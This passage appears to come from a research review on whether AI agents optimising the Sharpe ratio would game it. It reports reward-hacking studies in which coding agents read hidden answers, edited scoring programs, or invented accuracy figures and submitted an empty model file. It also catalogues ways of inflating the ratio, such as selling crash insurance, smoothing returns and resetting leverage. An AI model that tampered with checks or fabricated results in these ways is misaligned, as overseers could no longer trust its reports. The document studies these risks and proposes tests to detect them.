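*LiveOption* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to a direct test of gaming. The researchers gave eight language models simulated accounts and market data from 2025. In one task, the models managed a stock position for the year, either selling calls to earn income or buying puts for protection. The researchers used the Sharpe ratio to evaluate the results but did not give it to the models as a goal.

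Seven of the eight models earned less by selling calls than they would have by just holding the stocks, and all eight had a negative average information ratio, so selling calls did not make them look skilled. The account's largest fall from its peak shrank for six models and grew for two. These results cover only five stocks and one year, so they are weak evidence of how covered calls perform in general.

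In the other tasks, which allowed more choice, the models traded options around company earnings announcements and options that expired the same day. They mostly held positions that lost value as time passed, as bought options do. Each model lost money on more than half of the 102 days it traded same-day options. Across both tasks, the models had 38 unusually large gains and only five unusually large losses.

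This is the opposite of a crash insurer's record, which suggests that these models do not sell tail risk by default. A model given a Sharpe ratio to maximise might behave differently. The researchers also chose the models partly on cost, so the results may not apply to the most capable ones.

In a further experiment, when Luo and colleagues stopped showing three of the models their current positions, the average largest fall in the accounts during same-day trading rose from 4.4% to 12.4%. The change in returns was not statistically significant, so an evaluation based on returns alone could have missed the extra risk.

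### Agents that tamper with the score

The trading agents in these experiments could not change how researchers calculated their results. Coding agents sometimes can, which makes them more like a manager who decides how to value the fund's holdings. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models jobs such as cleaning data, investigating computer logs and making programs faster. Each job had an honest solution, but the agents could also find shortcuts, such as reading the answers from a hidden file or editing the program that measured their work.

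The table shows how often some of the models took a shortcut. The harder versions required more work but offered the same opportunities to cheat.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

In one case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a prediction model and report its accuracy. It read the checking program, which only confirmed that the report contained numbers and that a model file existed. It then invented plausible numbers and submitted an empty file. Infinity Q's founder exploited a similar weakness when he gave false inputs to an independent pricing service.

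The two DeepSeek models share the same design and initial training, but developers trained R1-Zero much more heavily with reinforcement learning. The large difference in their cheating suggests that this kind of training can encourage it, although other parts of their later training also differed. Cheating became much more common from the fifth step of a job, the first step that the agents could not check for themselves.

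When Thaman restricted access to files and protected the scoring system, the average rate of shortcuts fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of jobs the agents completed correctly hardly changed.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their rates may not apply to current ones. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a September review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) concludes from recent evidence that more capable models use more sophisticated methods to hack rewards and that models increasingly cheat on tests.

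The rates also depend heavily on the task and on what counts as cheating. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) asked agents to improve a machine-learning program's test score and let them edit the file that calculated it. The agents tried to change the scoring in about half of the runs, without being told to. That rate may reflect the agents' design more than language models in general. The researchers used two designs equally often, so the rate would be the same if one design always edited the file and the other never did. None of these attempts succeeded when the researchers calculated the score from a clean copy of the file that the agents could not edit.

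## What the known manipulations predict about agents told to maximise the ratio

The coding agents that altered their own scores exploited flaws in particular programs, whereas the Sharpe ratio's flaws are in its formula. Finance researchers have documented these flaws for decades, so we can predict which ones a trading agent might exploit before anyone tests one. The predictions depend on how the agent would arrive at a manipulation, since training can reinforce one by accident, a search can select one, or a model can work one out.

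### Accident, search and reasoning

Suppose an agent in training sells some puts at random, no crash follows, and its score rises. The training algorithm makes such sales more likely, and after enough repetitions they become the agent's policy. The agent doesn't need to know that the ratio is flawed. Rogero recounts a harmless example from OpenAI, which had built a scoring model to encourage a "nerdy" personality. The scoring model inadvertently gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins, and several versions of ChatGPT came to seem obsessed with them.

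A search can have the same effect without teaching any agent anything new. If a developer trains 100 agents from different random starting points and deploys the one with the best record, the winner may just be the one that sold the most insurance in a calm period. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) had one language model repeatedly revise another's instructions and keep the versions that earned more reward. In one task, the reward favoured agreeing with a user's delusions, but only if the user seemed to trust AI. This search found instructions that exploited the reward and stated the trick plainly. Models that learned such tricks through reinforcement learning mentioned them less consistently in their reasoning.

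Finally, a capable language model could sell puts because it has reasoned that the Sharpe ratio ignores skewness. Only this route requires intent, and even here the model may not consider it cheating. In Thaman's tests of coding agents, the models gave an explicit rationale for 72% of their shortcuts, according to Rogero, and often described the shortcuts as legitimate problem-solving.

Which safeguards can work depends on how the ratio gets inflated. An instruction not to game the ratio might change a model's plan, but it doesn't stop a developer from picking the luckiest of 100 agents.

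### Training on five years without a crash

If a crash has a 10% chance each year, the chance of five years without one is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%. Training data from such a period contains the premiums from selling insurance but none of the losses. The estimated probability of a crash is then zero, so crash losses add nothing to the measured variance. Under the formula for the best payoff, the agent can therefore raise its score by selling more and more insurance, and only margin requirements or position limits would stop it.

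Using a longer history lowers the chance of seeing no crash, but slowly. That chance is 35% over ten years and 12% over twenty, and it takes 29 years to fall below 5%. Mistakes are also correlated across firms. Agents trained on the same five years of market data all see the same crashes, so if one learns that selling insurance makes money without risk, the others probably will too.

A developer could instead train the agent on thousands of simulated five-year histories that contain crashes at their true frequency. Suppose a crash occurs in one year out of ten, and selling insurance earns an excess return of 5% in an ordinary year, with a volatility of 2%, and loses 45% in a crash year. The average excess return is 0.9 × 5% − 0.1 × 45%, or zero. The table shows the approximate annual Sharpe ratio for each kind of history.

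| Crash years in the history | Probability | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 2.5 |
| One | 33% | −0.2 |
| Two or more | 8% | −0.6 |

The average of these ratios is about 1.4, although the strategy earns nothing on average. A crash makes the mean negative but also greatly increases the standard deviation, so the ratio falls only slightly below zero. An agent that receives each history's ratio as its reward therefore has a strong incentive to sell insurance, even though its training data contain the right number of crashes. If the developer pools the returns from all the histories and calculates a single ratio, the result is zero and the incentive disappears.

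### Why an imperfect score leaves room for manipulation

In 2022, Joar Skalse, Nikolaus Howe, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and David Krueger studied agents that are scored on a proxy for the true objective. They called a proxy hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true objective. They proved that if the agent can choose from all possible policies, including random mixtures, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks the policies exactly as the true objective does or one of the two gives every policy the same score.

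In standard reinforcement learning, a policy's score is a weighted sum of how often it leads to each situation and action. We can picture each objective as an arrow pointing in the direction of change that improves it fastest. If the arrows for two objectives point in different directions, there is always another direction that improves one objective and worsens the other.

The Sharpe ratio isn't a weighted sum of this kind, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But for small changes in a portfolio, both the ratio and an investor's utility behave almost like weighted sums, and the same argument holds wherever their gradients point in different directions. The analyst with perfect foresight who throws away the largest gains is an extreme case.

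The definition of hackability does not cover every form of gaming. Smoothing, for example, raises the Sharpe ratio but leaves the investors' true return unchanged, so by itself it does not make the proxy hackable. The theorem also has an exception for agents that can choose only from a finite list of policies, where a proxy can differ from the true objective and still be safe. In practice, a fund can remove most of the opportunities for gaming by allowing its agent to hold only an index fund and cash in a few fixed proportions.

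The proof shows that a harmful change exists but not that training will find it, a question later experiments have addressed. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which the gap between a learned proxy and the true objective grew as optimisation became more intense. It also cites evidence that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model repeat things it already does occasionally, and an agent cannot be rewarded for a manipulation it never tries.

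### Which flaw an agent finds first

Lyu and colleagues built on this idea in November. They trained a small language model to solve mathematics problems, with another model judging its answers. Some judges accepted absurd answers, such as a single opening bracket or a bare claim that the answer was correct. For each kind of absurd answer, the researchers multiplied how often the model gave it before training by how often the judge accepted it, and called the product the answer's exposure.

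In 12 of the main training runs, the model learned to exploit the judge. In all 12, the first trick it adopted was the one with the highest exposure, but in only six was it also the one the judge accepted most often. In one comparison, the judge accepted one trick 90% of the time and another 61%. The model adopted the 61% trick first because it had started out using that trick several times as often.

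This suggests that trading agents will discover option selling long before false valuations. Suppose an untrained agent sells options that insure against a crash in 2% of its five-year training histories, and this raises its score in the 59% of those histories that have no crash. The agent then gets 1.2 rewarded attempts per 100 histories. If it changes a valuation input in one history out of 10,000 and always benefits, it gets only 0.01 per 100.

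In three of four runs designed to separate the two factors, the model later switched from its first trick to one that the judge accepted more often. An agent told to maximise the ratio could likewise eventually switch from selling insurance to false valuations, because those work even in histories with a crash. When the researchers made the judge reject the trick that had prevailed in an earlier run, the model adopted a different one, after a delay of only 10 or 20 training steps out of 300.

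Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When few honest answers are right, a successful trick scores further above that average. Beating the market is hard, so trading may be especially vulnerable to such tricks.

These results come from one small model. Its judge could only accept or reject, whereas a Sharpe ratio can take any value. The researchers had to plant the tricks in the model's earlier training because it would otherwise use them too rarely. In the three control runs without planted tricks, it did not learn to exploit the judge. The study is therefore better evidence about the order in which agents discover tricks than about how often they would discover them unaided.

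### Predictions for the five methods

The table applies this reasoning to each way of gaming the ratio. The last column covers AI agents separately because the evidence from human managers is often stronger.

| Method | What the agent must control | What rewards it | Trace it would leave | Evidence from AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling tail risk | Options, or frequent trades that copy them | Low volatility until a crash | Large losses in a simulated crash | Moderate: hedging networks speculated under a poor risk measure, but language models mostly bought options |
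| Smoothing | When it reports gains and losses | Low reported volatility | Serial correlation, and reports that differ from a broker's records | None from trading agents |
| Choosing marks | Valuation inputs, or the program that calculates the score | A higher reported mean, lower volatility, or both | Edited inputs, and sales below the marks | Indirect: coding agents have tampered with their scores |
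| Changing leverage | Position size, with knowledge of its own results | A higher ratio for the whole period | Leverage that rises after losses and resets on the evaluation date | Weak: agents trading for users showed no sign of it, but had no ratio to maximise |
| Reporting the best of many trials | The number of trials and which ones it reports | Luck | A long log of trials, and poor results on new data | Good for accidental selection, weak for deliberate padding |

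Smoothing is harder to classify than the table suggests, because an agent can benefit from it without controlling any reports. Suppose an agent divides money between two unrelated assets with the same average excess return and the same true volatility. One is valued at market prices, while the other's returns are smoothed with the earlier weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so its measured variance is 38% of the true figure. The mix with the highest measured Sharpe ratio puts 72% of the money in the smoothed asset, although an even split would have the highest true Sharpe ratio. The agent has made no false statement, and anyone reading its trading log would see only a preference for an asset that looked safe.

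A similar ambiguity affects insurance selling. If options are overpriced, an agent that sells them may be earning a premium that its user would accept. The agent makes the same trades whether it is exploiting the ratio or the overpricing. A researcher has to set option prices at their average payouts to tell which it is, and that is possible in a simulation but not in a real market.

How an agent uses leverage depends heavily on what it can observe. A network that sees only market prices cannot adjust its leverage in response to its own losses, but a language model usually can, because it needs to see its account balance to do its job. The most useful sign of manipulation is still a reset in leverage on the evaluation date.

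If a developer tests many agents and keeps the one with the highest ratio, the problem may lie entirely with the developer. Inspecting the winning agent's trades and reasoning would then reveal nothing wrong, because the only evidence is in the records of the discarded agents.

### From fund managers to AI agents

There is a mathematical reason to expect agents to behave like managers, even if greed, fees and career prospects don't motivate them. The formula for the best payoff contains only the average return, the probabilities and the prices of insurance. Any agent that comes close to maximising the ratio must therefore come close to that payoff, if it can trade the necessary options.

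But this prediction applies only to agents that come close to maximising the ratio. A language model told in a prompt to achieve a high Sharpe ratio may not have optimised anything. The models in the option-trading experiment mostly bought options, which a competent maximiser would have avoided. The prediction is therefore stronger for a network trained on millions of simulated trades than for a language model prompted to trade through a brokerage account.

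The training reward gives an agent a reason to seek a high ratio, much as fees and competition for investors do for a manager. Managers also leave others to bear the worst losses, and agents have a similar form of limited liability. An agent that loses everything in one training run starts the next with new capital, and if its reward is a Sharpe ratio, it may receive only a slightly negative score for the loss. Agents may even lack some of the restraints on managers, such as the fear of prison or the loss of their own savings.

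The objection is more convincing about frequency. Much of the evidence about managers comes from fraud cases, which are not a random sample, and from patterns that could have innocent causes. Foster and Young proved that an unskilled manager can copy a skilled one's track record, but their proof doesn't estimate how many managers do it. The evidence about managers is therefore a good source of manipulations to test for, but a poor basis for estimating how often an agent would use each one.

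Another objection is that someone who asks for a high Sharpe ratio probably wants a good investment, and a language model that has read about Long-Term Capital Management may realise this. But the model also learns from the same reading how to game the ratio, so its knowledge alone does not determine whether it will.

Evidence from coding tasks is discouraging. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how often models cheated under different instructions, and Rogero reproduces the results.

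| Addition to the instructions | Attempts with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Please do not cheat | 80% |
| Please do not reward hack | 70% |
| Use only methods that the designer likely intended | 95% |

Rogero also cites a July study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which found that o3, an older OpenAI model, increasingly followed the grader's preferences over human instructions as its training progressed. It is less clear whether newer models are better. Two of the studies Rogero reviews found that more capable models generally cheat more, each with an exception for one developer's models, while another found that they cheat less. Even if a model understands its user's wishes, that protects only against gaming the model would plan itself. Training could still reinforce gaming by accident, and a developer could still choose the agent that was merely luckiest.

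The most practical objection is that few agents have the necessary access. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) summarises a survey of UK financial firms that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October. In the survey, 80% of firms used agents to support decisions under human control, 46% let agents act within set limits, 22% gave them conditional autonomy, and only 2% gave them broad autonomy. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that fewer than 10% of firms expected agents to execute trades within a year, and that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater did not let AI decide trades. Only about 100 firms completed the full survey, and their answers were self-reported.

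Limiting an agent's access makes some manipulations unlikely, such as inflating valuations it cannot edit. But a human who approves trades one at a time may still approve a long series of option sales, each of which looks reasonable. And if an agent only proposes strategies, people who choose the one with the best backtest can still select a manipulation, even though the agent never trades.

### Agents that profit from market stress

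Financial regulators have mostly worried about a different kind of behaviour. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) that trading models might learn that stress increases their profits and then act to make it more likely. It thought such models could also collude or manipulate prices without the human manager's intention or awareness. That describes accidental reinforcement, although the committee presented it as a possible future scenario, not as something it had observed.

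An agent that games the Sharpe ratio by selling crash insurance has the opposite incentive, because it loses money in times of stress. To profit from causing a crash, an agent must have bought insurance or sold assets short, and must be large enough to move prices. Such positions usually lower the Sharpe ratio, because they bring small, steady costs and a rare large gain. The Bank's scenario is therefore more plausible for an agent rewarded for profit than for one rewarded for the ratio.

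Insurance sellers can still make a crash worse, because margin calls may force them to buy back options or sell shares. If many agents have trained on the same calm period, they will do this at the same time. Using a game-theoretic model of AI in finance, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) similarly find that AI amplifies existing weaknesses, namely leverage, shortages of cash and a lack of transparency, partly because AI systems use common data and act quickly. Their VoxEU column *AI financial crises* argues that stress that once took days or weeks to develop could now take minutes or hours. But AI could also stabilise markets, depending partly on the objectives people give it.

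On this view, a single agent that games its score matters less than many agents with the same positions. In his lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, Danielsson (2026) lists a runaway algorithm among the consequences that matter but do not threaten the whole system.

Officials' recent statements are more urgent, but they offer little new evidence about trading. In June, the Bank of England's deputy governor Breeden (2026) said in *Agents of change* that agents could amplify volatility, especially if their objectives drift. She added that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. Possible safeguards include building public-policy goals into agents' objectives and creating a switch to halt trading across the market. In November, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) noted that recent incidents had illustrated how difficult it is to control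 both individual agents and groups of them.

An agent that faithfully maximises the Sharpe ratio would sell crash insurance because of the objective it was given, so the problem does not require objective drift. Business Quarter, writing about the Bank's assessment, makes the related point that harm could arise even if every system works as intended.

### An experiment that could refute the predictions

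Researchers could test these predictions directly in a simulated market. They would create an index with a 10% chance of crashing each year, and price every option at its average payout, so that selling insurance earns nothing in the long run. To give the agents an honest way to succeed, they would also provide a signal that predicts the index slightly better than chance. The agents could trade the index, options and a riskless asset, and see their own results.

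The researchers would compare a network trained by reinforcement learning, a search over written instructions and an untrained language model told to maximise the ratio. They would repeat the training with three rewards: the average of the Sharpe ratios from separate five-year histories, a single Sharpe ratio for all the histories pooled, and the manipulation-proof performance measure. Finally, they would impose a crash on every agent's portfolio and record the loss. This measures tail risk directly, without waiting for a crash or inferring the risk from returns.

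| Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Trained networks sell more insurance when the reward is the average of separate ratios than when it is the pooled ratio | Similar losses in the imposed crash under both rewards |
| Insurance selling is more common when the honest signal is weak | The same amount at every signal strength |
| Agents that can see their results raise leverage after losses and reset it on the evaluation date | No change in behaviour when the researchers move the date |
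| Without options, agents rely more on changing leverage | No increase in leverage after losses |
| An untrained language model sells less insurance than a trained network | Equal or larger losses for the untrained model |

If the effect were large, with 60% of the networks selling insurance under one reward and 20% under another, about 25 training runs with each reward would have roughly an 80% chance of producing a statistically significant difference. The first prediction matters most because it follows most directly from the formula. If the networks used the signal and ignored the insurance despite the large reward for selling it, the argument from managers to agents would need serious revision.

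Central banks are already building a suitable setting. *Project Logos* (2026), a collaboration between the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and the Deutsche Bundesbank, observes language-model agents that manage portfolios in a simulated market. Its aims, according to a summary, include comparing them with rule-based agents and testing ways to influence behaviour. The project focuses on whether agents act alike and amplify stress, so researchers would have to add an options market and the different rewards.

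The same setting could help show whether a language model sells insurance because training accidentally reinforced doing so or because the model has reasoned about the score. After training the model on the average of separate ratios, the researchers could tell it that investors will now judge the fund on a single ratio over fifty years. A model that had reasoned about the score should stop selling, since a fifty-year record will almost certainly include a crash. If it keeps selling, accidental reinforcement becomes the more likely explanation, although the model might have misunderstood the new rule. Asking it to estimate the chance of a crash over fifty years would help rule out a misunderstanding.
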